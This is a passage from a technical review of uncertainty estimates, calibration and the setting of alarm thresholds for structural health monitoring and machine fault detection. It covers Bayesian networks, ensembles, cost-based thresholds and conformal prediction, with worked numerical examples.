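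In *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cho, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the slow method on specimens of carbon fibre, a material common in aircraft wings. They had data from eight specimens, one sound and seven with cracks of 1 to 15 mm. A machine bent each specimen repeatedly while 12 strain gauges recorded local strain and a camera system measured it at 168 points. They wanted to reconstruct the strain at all 168 points from the 12 gauges, since a structure in service would have only the gauges.

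They first compressed the 168 values into eight numbers that kept about 95 per cent of the variation. They then trained a network to predict those eight numbers and a noise level for each, and drew 1,000 sets of weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For each specimen type, they used four of the five test runs for training and the other for testing.

The predictions accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the compressed strain values in every test, and each reconstruction took 0.53 seconds on a desktop processor. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were both high near the crack tip. Aleatoric uncertainty was also high at an edge far from the gauges, where some of the training data were abnormal. When Cho and colleagues increased the training data from 300 to 900 samples per run, the epistemic uncertainty shrank and the estimated noise levels changed much less, as the definitions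 imply. They suggest checking the sensors where only aleatoric uncertainty is high, and collecting more data where epistemic uncertainty is high.

The most useful result for setting alarms is that Cho and colleagues found no clear relation between crack length and overall epistemic uncertainty. In this experiment, high uncertainty indicated that the strain estimate might be wrong, not that the damage was severe.

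Cho and colleagues do not show whether the stated spreads have the right width. They chose two constants by hand, one of which divides the estimated noise by 20 before the sampling begins, and a different choice would have changed the epistemic spread. They report the size of the errors, but not how often the true values fell inside the 95 per cent intervals. Every crack length in the test also appeared in the training data, so they did not test the network on a new crack. The network produces a map of strain, which someone would still have to convert into a probability of damage.

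### Ensembles and a comparison on bearings

An ensemble is a set of ordinary networks trained separately from different random starting points. Each network predicts an average and a variance, and the software combines these predictions with the same sum as for the five crack models. Training five networks takes about five times as long as training one, but the method needs no special mathematics.

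Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, compared ensembles with the other network methods on a public set of vibration recordings from bearings. The recordings cover a healthy condition and five faults. The researchers left each of the six conditions out of training in turn, then counted how often the network's uncertainty was high enough to flag the missing condition as unfamiliar. These are the averages with the more cautious of their two cut-offs:

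| Method | Unseen condition flagged | Familiar data flagged by mistake | Unseen condition flagged when it was the healthy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 10 runs | 71.4% | 9.0% | 41.4% |
| Bayesian network, 10 draws | 70.4% | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| Four networks of one design | 93.9% | 14.6% | 95.9% |
| Four networks of two designs | 97.5% | 10.3% | 96.9% |

The ensembles did much better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The networks also differed in design, and the Bayesian network had random weights only in its final layers. The researchers also cut the recordings into overlapping pieces and divided them at random between training and testing. Parts of the same stretch of signal therefore appear in both, so the familiar test data resemble the training data more closely than new recordings from the same machine would.

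Studies outside engineering support this, with some qualifications. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found ensembles the most accurate and best calibrated of four methods for classifying photographs. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian networks. Large ensembles of ordinary networks did better on familiar data, but the Bayesian ensembles handled unfamiliar data better.

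An ensemble's members learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong answer. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) found that an ensemble's spread was the better guide to error when conditions had changed enough to make the members disagree, but that dropout was more dependable when they had converged. Dropout is also fast. Liang and Sajedi (2020), in *Deep Bayesian U-Nets for Efficient, Robust and Reliable Post-Disaster Damage Localization*, used it to locate earthquake damage in a simulated ten-storey frame. Each assessment took about 6 milliseconds with 100 runs, and further runs brought little improvement. The spread was generally larger where the network made mistakes.

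### When a reading is unfamiliar

High epistemic uncertainty means that a reading differs from the training data, and the designer has to decide how the system should handle such readings. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles on fault-free data to predict what a sensor should read. Their system reports a fault only if the measurement is more than 2.576 predicted standard deviations from the prediction and the epistemic uncertainty is low. If that uncertainty is high, the system labels the reading out of range and draws no conclusion about whether there is a fault.

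They tested the two parts of the rule on a simulated pair of water tanks, the exhaust treatment system of a truck and a petrol engine. Each cell below gives the PFA, followed by the share of faults missed:

| System | Fixed threshold | Threshold that widens with uncertainty | The same, with unfamiliar readings set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 4.3% / 14.2% | 1.2% / 15.1% | 1.2% / 16.8% |
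| Truck exhaust | 15.0% / 36.5% | 3.8% / 47.9% | 3.7% / 50.9% |
| Petrol engine | 2.5% / 34.6% | 0.5% / 35.9% | 0.5% / 38.4% |

Nearly all of the fall in false alarms came from the widening threshold. Setting unfamiliar readings aside hardly changed the PFA, presumably because the healthy test data resembled the healthy training data, and it led to more missed faults in all three systems. It helped to identify which part was faulty. In the water tanks, the average rate at which individual checks responded to faults that should not affect them fell from 9.1 to 2.2 per cent, but the same checks missed 44 per cent of the faults they should have caught, up from 23 per cent.

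The extra misses occur because the network was trained only on healthy data, so a real fault is unlike anything in its training data. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which an abnormal input value may not raise the ensemble's uncertainty at all if that input had little influence during training. A separate check that flags any combination of inputs outside the training range did better than the ensemble on two of the three systems by the paper's combined error measure.

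### Treating the uncertainty as the alarm

Najera-Flores, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Reasoner Based on Bayes Risk for Damage Detection in Structural Systems*, take the opposite approach and treat motion unlike the training data as the sign of damage. They simulate a rod made up of masses, springs and dampers, with one short region whose behaviour is unknown. A neural network learns that region's stiffness and damping forces from the motion at its edges. The network is designed to keep different inputs apart as they pass through its layers, and its last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, so the predictive variance rises when the motion differs from the training data.

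They simulated damage by adding friction-like losses at five levels, or by making one stiffness term 2 to 100 times larger, in some cases gradually. They also added 5 per cent noise to the measurements. The test for damage has four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the predictive variance at each moment in a window of time.
2. Measure how widely those values spread, using the interquartile range (the width of the middle half).
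3. Resample the window many times to find how much that range varies by chance.
4. Compare it with the range from a healthy baseline, and report damage if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

The last step sets a nominal probability of false alarm (PFA) of 5 per cent. The test checks for a change in the spread of the variance, so a decrease in the spread would also trigger it.

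Longer windows improved detection across the damage types. When damage grew gradually, the healthy and damaged ranges began to separate only after about 1,000 time steps. They then became hard to tell apart again until about 1,600, because the variance rises and falls with the vibration. Waiting also adds to the expected cost, which the researchers calculate as Bayes risk.

The simulation only partly tests whether the detector can tell damage from unfamiliar loading. Two of the healthy test cases began with the rod bent into shapes absent from the network's training data, which is a mild form of new loading. Every damaged case began from the training shape, so the study did not test damage and new loading together. It also did not vary the temperature. A frost that stiffened the rod could change the variance much as damage does, and the four steps would not distinguish the two.

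Unfamiliar measurements are good evidence of damage only when the training data cover nearly all the conditions a healthy structure meets. Suppose damage is present on 0.1 per cent of days and always makes the measurements look unfamiliar. If unusual weather does the same on 2 per cent of healthy days, a day with unfamiliar measurements has about a 5 per cent chance of damage. If a longer training period cuts that 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance rises to about 50 per cent.

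Engineers can also distinguish damage from temperature effects by their patterns. A temperature change affects the whole structure and reverses with the weather, whereas a crack affects one area and does not reverse. *SPECTRA* (2026) uses the first difference in a simulation where a slow temperature cycle changes the stiffness of an entire structure and local damage appears at 90 seconds. Its software corrects for temperature, and it raised a lasting alarm after the damage and no lasting false alarm before it. This would be harder on a real bridge, because the sun heats it unevenly.

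Najera-Flores and colleagues also retrained their network on data from the most severely stiffened rod. This took 15 minutes and reduced the predictive variance by several orders of magnitude, because the training data now included the damaged state. The weights of the stiffness network changed significantly but those of the damping network did not, which correctly indicated the kind of damage they had simulated. After an inspection, such an update would give the owner a new baseline for tracking further growth. Updating without an inspection would stop the alarm before anyone had checked the damage.

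### Checking the probabilities against what happens

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When it gives a 2 per cent chance of damage, damage should be present about 2 per cent of the time. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 1 per cent of members have damage, a model that gives every member a 1 per cent chance is calibrated but does not help engineers choose which to inspect.

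Analysts usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They group predictions by stated probability, then plot the observed frequency in each group against the average stated probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) applies the ECE to machine faults, comparing the confidence in each diagnosis with the share of diagnoses that are correct. It suggests issuing an alarm only when the calibrated confidence exceeds a threshold.

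The ECE is a poor guide when damage is rare. A model that always gave a 0.1 per cent chance of damage, when the true rate was 1 per cent, would be wrong by a factor of ten and still have an ECE of only 0.009. *EVEREST* (2026), a study of solar flare forecasts, shows how the common outcome can dominate the average. Its calibration error was 0.0097 on 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 on 104 periods with one. Weighted by the number of periods, the two combine to about 0.010, so the flares hardly register. (The high figure for flares does not prove that the forecasts were bad, because a forecaster who correctly gave each of those periods a 10 per cent chance would also score badly on them.)

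A good overall score may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy at the probabilities where an owner has to decide. *A Physics-Aware Variational Graph Autoencoder for Joint Modal Identification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates how structures vibrate and reports calibration errors of 0.077 to 0.163 for frequency, which it describes as good. Errors of that size may be tolerable in the coverage of confidence intervals, which is what the paper measures, but an error of 0.077 in a probability of damage would be more than five times the 1.4 per cent break-even. The analyst should instead group the predictions between, say, 0.5 and 3 per cent separately and check their calibration.

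Two corrections matter especially at low probabilities, and the first is for the base rate. In the bearing data that Jalayer and colleagues used, the six conditions are equally common, so five examples in six are faulty. A network trained on equal numbers of healthy and damaged cases gives probabilities suited to a structure in which half of all members are damaged. If it gives a 90 per cent chance of damage, the odds are 9 to 1. If only 1 per cent of members are actually damaged, the odds become 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8 per cent.

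*Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes overconfidence as part of a common problem, which is that the probabilities from deep networks often fail to match observed frequencies. A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen to improve the fit on separate data. Dividing by 2 leaves a probability of 50 per cent unchanged but raises 1 per cent to 9 per cent. The ranking of the cases and the accuracy at a threshold of 50 per cent stay the same, but a system with a threshold of 1.4 per cent would behave very differently. If most of the data used to choose the constant lie near 50 per cent, they provide little evidence of whether the constant is right at 1 per cent.

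### Too little damage to check against

Suppose a model gives each of many bridge members a 0.5 per cent chance of damage, and the owner wants to be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is below 1.4 per cent. Inspectors would have to examine 213 members and find no damage. Even if the true rate were 0.5 per cent, they would find at least one damaged member about two times in three, and would then have to examine more. To show that a rate is below 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 members without damage.

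The members also have to be reasonably independent. A year of daily readings from one sound bridge provides 365 predictions, but they all concern the same steel, so they are much weaker evidence than predictions for 365 different bridges. Inspectors must also check members that raised no alarm, because otherwise nobody will learn how often members given a low probability of damage were in fact damaged.

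When damage is rare, a model is harder to train as well as to check. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that calibration became worse as one class became rarer. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) reports that penalizing errors on extreme events during training made forecasts of those events better calibrated, but sometimes made the forecasts worse overall. An owner who acts only on extreme cases might accept that trade-off, but the training data must still include some extreme cases.

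Where possible, it helps to check a measured quantity instead of a yes or no. If inspectors measure 50 cracks, an engineer can count how many lie outside the model's 90 per cent intervals. About five should, and fifteen would show that the intervals are too narrow. Each crack provides information even if none exceeds its limit. But 50 cracks provide almost no information about errors of four standard deviations. The check could therefore show that a spread of 1 mm should have been 3 mm, but it could not confirm the figure of 0.003 per cent.

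Simulations can supply more cases of damage. In *Self- and Domain-Awareness for Machine Learning in NDE and SHM*, Fakih, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) used simulated ultrasound from corroded surfaces to develop an ensemble that also detects unsuitable input. Such data can show that the software works as intended, but not that real corrosion scatters sound as the simulation assumes.

### Temperature, drift and recalibration

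Good calibration can disappear when conditions change. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, a network using dropout had a calibration error of 0.021 on ordinary photographs and 0.251 on heavily distorted ones. Its accuracy fell from 94 to 58 per cent, but its confidence did not fall by as much. The review *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025) lists temperature, traffic, wind and sensor faults among the changes that alter monitoring data while the structure remains sound. These changes can also hide the early signs of damage.

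Subtracting the reading expected under current conditions, as described earlier for jet engines, is not enough if temperature also changes the scatter of the readings. *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026) describes such a case at KW51, a steel railway bridge in Belgium whose natural frequencies vary much more in cold weather. Suppose an engineer sets an alarm at three standard deviations either side of the expected reading, using the standard deviation from mild weather, so that 0.27 per cent of readings from an undamaged bridge cross it. If the standard deviation doubles in a frost, 13 per cent will cross it, or about three of the 24 hourly readings each day.

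Neumann and colleagues therefore estimate both the average and the scatter expected at the current temperature and humidity, and judge each reading against both. At KW51, they compared five ways of making the estimate. Four avoided the cluster of false alarms that ordinary methods produce in cold weather, and the fifth produced only a small cluster, at the lower of two alarm limits. Most of the five also detected the change in the bridge well, though that change was strengthening work, not damage. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) extends the idea to whole daily curves of frequency and temperature at the same bridge.

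Their second bridge, a concrete one over a motorway near Hamburg, shows how gaps in the training data can lead to extra false alarms. They trained their models on strain readings from July 2023 to the start of February 2024, and set a limit that 0.1 per cent of the training readings exceeded. About 3,000 ten-minute readings were expected in the three weeks before researchers placed bags of sand on the bridge to imitate damage, so there should have been about three false alarms. A simple model, which added the separate effects of temperature and humidity, produced 13. A more flexible one, which let those effects depend on each other, produced 65 and also detected the added weight less often.

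The researchers suggest that those weeks brought combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the training data, so the flexible model had little data to support its predictions. Consecutive readings resemble each other, so the 65 may represent only a few separate episodes. Even so, a PFA set on seven months of data was several times too low within weeks. A designer would do better to train on at least a full year of data and to prefer the simpler model until the data cover most weather combinations.

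Sensors and structures also change slowly, so engineers have to recalibrate from time to time. They can use recent data from the healthy structure to restore the intended probability of false alarm (PFA), but not to check whether the probability of detection (POD) has changed.

Automatic recalibration can also hide slowly growing damage. Suppose a growing crack raises the damage index by 0.05 standard deviations a day, and the alarm sounds when the index is 2 standard deviations above its baseline. With a fixed baseline, the alarm sounds after 40 days. If the software resets the baseline every day to the average of the previous 30 days, the index stays less than 0.8 standard deviations above it and the alarm never sounds. An owner can guard against this by keeping a second, fixed baseline from a time when inspectors had confirmed that the structure was sound, and replacing it only after another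 inspection.

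## Setting the alarm threshold

An owner who has put a cost on each of the four outcomes and has a reasonably trustworthy probability of damage can calculate the threshold, but few do. Cappello and Zonta observe in *Expected Utility Theory for Monitoring-Based Decision Making* that managers usually act on experience or common sense, even when they have a rigorous estimate of a structure's condition.

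### The rule that minimises expected cost

As before, F is the extra cost of a false alarm (false alarm minus correct silence), M is the extra cost of a miss (miss minus correct alarm), and p is the probability of damage. By the break-even calculation given earlier, the system should warn when

p > F / (F + M).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and warns against measuring the four costs from different baselines. Suppose a miss costs 1,050,000, and a correct alarm costs 50,000 for the repair but avoids a loss of 1,000,000. An engineer who enters the correct alarm as a gain of 950,000 counts the avoided loss twice, because the cost of a miss already includes it. This doubles M from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 and roughly halves the threshold.

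M also depends on how much loss a warning can still prevent. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018) includes this in its cost model as the share of the loss that an intervention avoids. In the paper's railway example, the intervention also costs more as maintenance becomes urgent. If a late warning prevents half as much loss as an early one, M halves and the threshold roughly doubles. If it prevents no loss, M is zero and the warning is not worth issuing.

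The same rule can apply directly to a sensor reading. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a reading multiplies the odds of damage in Bayes' theorem. With a base rate b, the system should warn when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (F / M).

The left side depends on the sensors, and the right side depends on the structure and the prices. If the base rate or a price changes, the designer only has to recalculate the right side.

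### A worked example

Suppose that damage is present at 1 per cent of decisions, and that the costs are 0 for correctly giving no alarm, 10,000 for a false alarm, 50,000 for a correct alarm and 1,050,000 for a miss. F is 10,000 and M is 1,000,000, so the system should warn when the probability of damage exceeds 10,000 / 1,010,000, or 0.99 per cent. The equivalent threshold for the likelihood ratio is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99.

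Suppose also that the damage index follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for a healthy member and on 2 for a damaged one. The likelihood ratio at a reading x is then e^(2x − 2), which equals 0.99 at x = 0.995. The table compares this cut with others:

| Warn above | PFA | POD | Alarms that are true | Expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warn | 100% | 100% | 1% | 10,400 |
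| 0 | 50% | 98% | 2% | 5,680 |
| 0.995 | 16% | 84% | 5% | 3,660 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 11% | 4,610 |
| 2.326 | 1% | 37% | 27% | 6,880 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 54% | 8,930 |
| Never warn | 0% | 0% | none | 10,500 |

Of the total cost of 3,660 at the best threshold, 500 is for responding to damage, which would be necessary even with a perfect detector. The rest is split almost equally between false alarms and missed damage.

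A threshold of three standard deviations is a common default in industrial control charts. In this example, it costs more than twice as much as the best threshold. It would be the cheapest only if a miss cost 1.8 times as much as a false alarm, but here a miss costs 100 times as much.

The exact threshold matters much less. Moving it half a standard deviation either way raises the expected cost by about 16 per cent, so rough cost estimates are usually good enough.

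### Why most alarms can be false

At the best threshold, about 19 in 20 alarms are false. In 100,000 decisions, the system would raise 843 true alarms and about 15,800 false ones. Each true alarm saves 1,000,000, and for every true alarm there are about 19 false ones, which together cost about 190,000.

Raising the threshold to 3 would make more than half of the alarms true. It would avoid about 15,700 false alarms and save 157 million, but miss another 684 cases of damage, at a cost of 684 million.

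On average, an alarm indicates a 5 per cent chance of damage, well above the break-even chance of 1 per cent. Among alarms that only just cross the threshold, about 100 are false for every true one. Those 100 false alarms together cost as much as the one true alarm saves, so lowering the threshold further would lose money.

This calculation assumes that people respond to every alarm. If frequent false alarms led staff to ignore one alarm in five at random, the expected cost would rise from 3,660 to about 5,030. A threshold of 1.645 would then be cheaper, at 4,610, provided that staff responded to every alarm, since it would trigger far fewer of them.

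### What a wrong probability costs

A miscalibrated probability costs money only when it leads to the wrong decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the exact amount. If the stated probability is on the wrong side of the threshold, the average loss is

(F + M) × the distance between the true frequency and the threshold.

An error in the estimated probability of damage causes a loss only when the estimate and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of the alarm threshold. Suppose a model gives a 0.5 per cent chance of damage for a group of readings when the true frequency is 3 per cent. In the worked example, the system stays silent when it should warn, and the loss is about 20,300 per reading. If the model gives 3 per cent when the true frequency is 30 per cent, the error is much larger but causes no loss, because the system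 would warn at either probability.

Over all readings, the increase in expected cost depends on how far the model's odds of damage are wrong. In the example, the expected cost rises by about 19 per cent if the model overstates or understates the odds by a factor of 3, and by about 70 per cent if the factor is 10.

Training on equal numbers of healthy and damaged cases, without correcting for the base rate, causes a much larger error. The stated odds of damage are then 99 times too high. A system that warned whenever the stated probability exceeded 0.99 per cent would raise an alarm for 90 per cent of healthy readings. Its expected cost would be about 9,450, only slightly less than the cost of always warning.

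The designer can correct the probabilities or move the threshold. Here a threshold of 49.7 per cent on the uncorrected probabilities leads to the same decisions as 0.99 per cent on the corrected ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works whenever the true frequency of damage never falls as the stated probability rises. Correcting the probabilities is more convenient in one respect, because the designer can then change the costs of false alarms and missed damage without working out the shift in the threshold again.

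They also tested six language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, with thresholds from 1 to 99 per cent. Their estimate of the loss closely predicted how much each model gained from recalibration. General measures of calibration error predicted this gain very poorly, because they include errors too far from the threshold to change any decision.

Recalibration cannot fix a model that groups unlike cases together. Suppose a model gives every member of a group a 2 per cent chance of damage, when half really have a 0.2 per cent chance and the other half 3.8 per cent. The model is calibrated, but it triggers needless warnings for the safer half, at an average loss of about 8,000 each. Fixing this requires finding what separates the two halves, such as the age of the steel, and adding it to the model's inputs.

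### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

Owners who cannot estimate a base rate or agree on the cost of a miss can instead fix the PFA and look for the detector with the highest POD. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which Todd, in *Data-to-Decision in SHM*, presents alongside Bayesian and risk-based detection as a way to turn monitoring data into decisions.

By the Neyman-Pearson theorem, the detector with the highest POD for a given limit on the PFA raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Each reading that the designer adds to the alarm region raises both the PFA and the POD. The readings with the highest likelihood ratio add the most POD per unit of PFA, so the designer should include those first and stop when the PFA reaches its limit.

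For the single index in the worked example, the likelihood ratio rises with the reading, so the alarm region is every reading above a single threshold. The designer can set that threshold from healthy data alone. With several sensors, the designer also needs a model of damage to decide how much weight to give each one.

Colombo, Todd and colleagues (2022), in *On Statistical Multi-Objective Optimization of Sensor Networks and Optimal Detector Derivation*, design such a detector for a simulated metal plate with cracks. Their damage index is the squared difference between the current strain and a baseline. No formula gives the threshold, so they simulate many sets of healthy readings and find the value that only the allowed share of them exceeds. The theorem assumes that the size of the change is known, but they estimate it from the readings, so their detector is a sensible approximation that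 isn't guaranteed to be the best possible.

Inspectors already do roughly this. According to Xia and colleagues, they generally set the threshold high enough to make the probability of false alarm (PFA) acceptably low, which in most applications means negligible, and then check whether the probability of detection (POD) is good enough.

A low probability of false alarm (PFA) can be expensive. In the worked example, a PFA of 1 per cent means missing 63 per cent of the damage, at an expected cost of 6,880. That threshold would be the cheapest only if a miss cost seven times as much as a false alarm. An owner who fixes a PFA should work out this implied ratio, even from a rough base rate, and check whether it is believable.

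Colombo and colleagues suggest that aiming for the best detection performance might suit safety-critical uses such as airliner inspection, while aiming for the lowest cost might suit factories trying to reduce downtime. But a strict limit on false alarms does not ensure safety by itself, as the 63 per cent miss rate shows. The Neyman-Pearson approach is most useful when damage data are scarce, or when a crew can respond to only a fixed number of alarms.

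### A fixed safety limit

An owner can also issue a warning whenever the probability of damage or failure exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the response costs. This makes sense when a regulator has set the limit, or when the parties refuse to put a monetary value on deaths. This rule is also easy to explain and audit.

Like any threshold, the limit implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the owner in the worked example warns whenever the chance of damage exceeds 0.1 per cent. The system then misses under 2 per cent of damage, but 56 per cent of healthy readings trigger an alarm and the expected cost is about 6,220. The owner is acting as if a miss cost 999 times as much as a false alarm. That ratio may be right if a miss could kill someone, but the limit is a poor choice if the true ratio is 100.

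Li and colleagues object that a fixed limit does not adjust to changes in uncertainty and cost. In their analysis of the Vänersborg Bridge, they varied the cost of rebuilding and deaths relative to the cost of detours and delays. As this relative cost rose, the best threshold fell and the warning came earlier, as the formula predicts.

### Sending doubtful readings to inspection

The choice so far has been between warning and silence, but often there is a cheaper option in between, such as having an engineer look through the data. Suppose such a check costs 2,000 in the worked example and always reveals whether damage is present. Compared with making the right decision for free,

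- silence costs p × 1,000,000,
- a full warning costs (1 − p) × 10,000, and
- the check costs 2,000.

The check is the cheapest of the three options when p is between 0.2 and 80 per cent. Using it in this range lowers the expected cost from 3,660 to about 1,710. However, 43 per cent of all readings then need a check, which may be more than the staff can handle.

Checks are rarely perfect. If this one misses a tenth of the damage, the band shrinks to damage probabilities between 0.22 and 7.3 per cent, because at higher probabilities the risk of missing damage outweighs the saving. The expected cost is then about 2,340. An owner who kept the wider band would be relying on the imperfect check for some of the most suspicious readings.

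*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's rejection rule. The paper calculates the highest price at which human review pays for itself by dividing the saving from fewer errors by the share of cases sent for review. For the perfect check and the wide band above, that price is about 6,500 per check. If the owner narrows the band as the price rises, checking remains worthwhile for some readings up to about 9,900.

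### Conformal prediction from healthy data

All these calculations need a model of how the readings are distributed. Conformal prediction replaces that model with a ranking of past readings. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, uses it to set an alarm limit from healthy data alone:

1. Collect n readings from a period when the structure was known to be healthy.
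2. Give each reading a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from a typical value.
3. Choose the false-alarm rate, α.
4. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up, as the limit.
5. Warn when a new score exceeds the limit.

The method works because a new healthy reading comes from the same source as the past ones. With 99 past scores, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th-lowest past score only if it takes one of the top five places, so the PFA is at most 5 per cent. The readings need not follow a bell curve, but they must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Strictly, the typical value in the second step should come from separate data, because otherwise the new reading is treated differently from the old ones.

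A small false-alarm rate requires a lot of data. To match a three-sigma chart, Burger sets α at 0.0027, which requires at least 370 healthy readings. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the system never raises an alarm.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of healthy data that the designer might have collected. With exactly 370 independent readings, the limit has about a 13 per cent chance of giving more than twice the intended false-alarm rate, though more data reduce this risk.

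### A fire alarm with a chosen miss rate

A designer who has examples of damage can use the same ranking to control misses instead. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to decide when to alert at a chosen miss rate. Sandireddy (2026) tests it more fully on fire-detection cameras in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*.

Sandireddy used two publicly available detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, which are small neural networks that draw boxes around suspected fire or smoke and give each box a confidence score. The simplest way to get one score for an image is to use its highest box score. With the same alarm threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3 per cent of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4 per cent, so a confidence of 0.5 meant something different for each detector.

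To set a better threshold, Sandireddy sorted the scores of n images known to contain fire or smoke. The threshold for a target miss rate α is the kth-lowest score, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. With 99 such images and a 5 per cent target, it is the fifth-lowest score. A new image of fire or smoke scores below this threshold only if its score is among the five lowest of all 100.

The test used 4,306 images, split at random into two halves 200 times, with one half setting the threshold and the other checking it. These are the average results for the simplest score:

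| Target miss rate | YOLOv8n: missed / false alarms | YOLOv5s: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% / 1.3% | 9.9% / 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% / 2.3% | 4.9% / 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% / 9.2% | 0.9% / 6.9% |

The method met every target on average. For the 5 per cent target, the two detectors' typical thresholds were 0.277 and 0.420, so no single value would have suited both. Across the three scoring methods in the study, false alarms ranged from 1.2 to 3.0 per cent at the 5 per cent target and from 6.7 to 21.9 per cent at the 1 per cent target. The stricter target caused more false alarms because the detectors drew no box on some fire images, which they would miss at any useful threshold.

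The owner cannot choose a target from the ranking alone. At the worked example's prices, and with fire in 1 per cent of images, YOLOv8n's errors would cost about 1,110 per image at the 10 per cent target, 710 at 5 per cent and 1,000 at 1 per cent. If fire were ten times rarer, the 10 per cent target would be the cheapest of the three.

The detectors were also less reliable for smoke alone than the overall figures suggest. At the 5 per cent target, they caught more than 99 per cent of images with both fire and smoke, but only about 92 and 91 per cent of those with smoke alone. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system would need a separate threshold for it. The random halves also come from the same collection, which contains some near-duplicate images, so they probably resemble each other more than they would resemble pictures from a newly installed camera.

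### Conformal risk control

Some misses matter more than others, and conformal risk control extends the method to losses of different sizes. The designer gives each damaged case a loss between 0 and 1 that can only stay the same or fall as the alarm threshold is lowered. For each possible threshold, the designer then

1. adds up the losses over n known cases of damage,
2. adds 1, the worst possible loss for the next case, and
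3. divides by n + 1.

The method is to use the highest threshold that keeps the result within the target. Suppose an engineer has 99 known cracks and wants an average loss of at most 5 per cent. The losses on those cracks may then total at most 4. If a missed long crack counts as 1 and a missed short one as 0.2, the system could miss four long cracks or twenty short ones. If every miss counts as 1, the method is the same as the fire-alarm rule.

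The original method does not allow the total cost of false alarms and misses as the loss, because this cost can both fall and rise as the cut increases. In the worked example, the expected cost falls from 10,400 to 3,660 and then climbs again. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) points out that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly with such losses. It gives new guarantees for them, provided that the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable, meaning that slight changes in the data change the threshold little. A designer without such a procedure can control the miss rate and use the prices to choose the target, as in the fire example.

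### When average coverage hides the rare class

Conformal prediction often produces a set of possible labels instead of an alarm. For each candidate label, the software checks whether the reading would be unusual, and it keeps the label if it would not. With α at 10 per cent, the set contains the true label at least 90 per cent of the time. This share is called coverage, and it is guaranteed only on average over all cases.

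When one class is rare, average coverage can look good while coverage of that class is poor. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) shows this with data on whether drug molecules can enter the brain. Coverage was 90.2 per cent overall, but 98.1 per cent for the common class and 64.8 per cent for the rare one. The common class was 3.26 times as large, so each percentage point it gained above the average allowed the rare class to fall 3.26 points below. In another data set, where 8 per cent of molecules were toxic, coverage of the toxic ones was 4.2 per cent.

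Damage is usually even rarer, and coverage can then mislead in the same way as accuracy. If 1 per cent of cases involve damage, prediction sets that always contain only the label "healthy" have 99 per cent coverage.

The remedy is to set a separate limit for each class, using examples of that class. This raised coverage of the rare class in the brain data to 90.3 per cent but made the sets somewhat larger. Singh and colleagues found an average gain of 61.7 percentage points for the rare class across 15 data sets, including one on failures in truck air systems. They then send each case to a human unless its set contains exactly one label, which creates a middle band for inspection. But the width of that band depends on α, not on the prices, so the owner still has to check that the reviews are worth their cost.

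*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) explains that a separate limit on errors can be guaranteed for a class only when there are examples of that class. A bridge owner who has never recorded a fractured weld can therefore use healthy data to get a guarantee about false alarms, but not about missed weld fractures.

### A false-alarm guarantee that does not hold

In *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) apply prediction sets to bearings that are healthy or have one of three faults. They state that the probability of calling a healthy bearing faulty is at most α. In their proof, they claim that this bound follows from coverage, but it does not, for two reasons.

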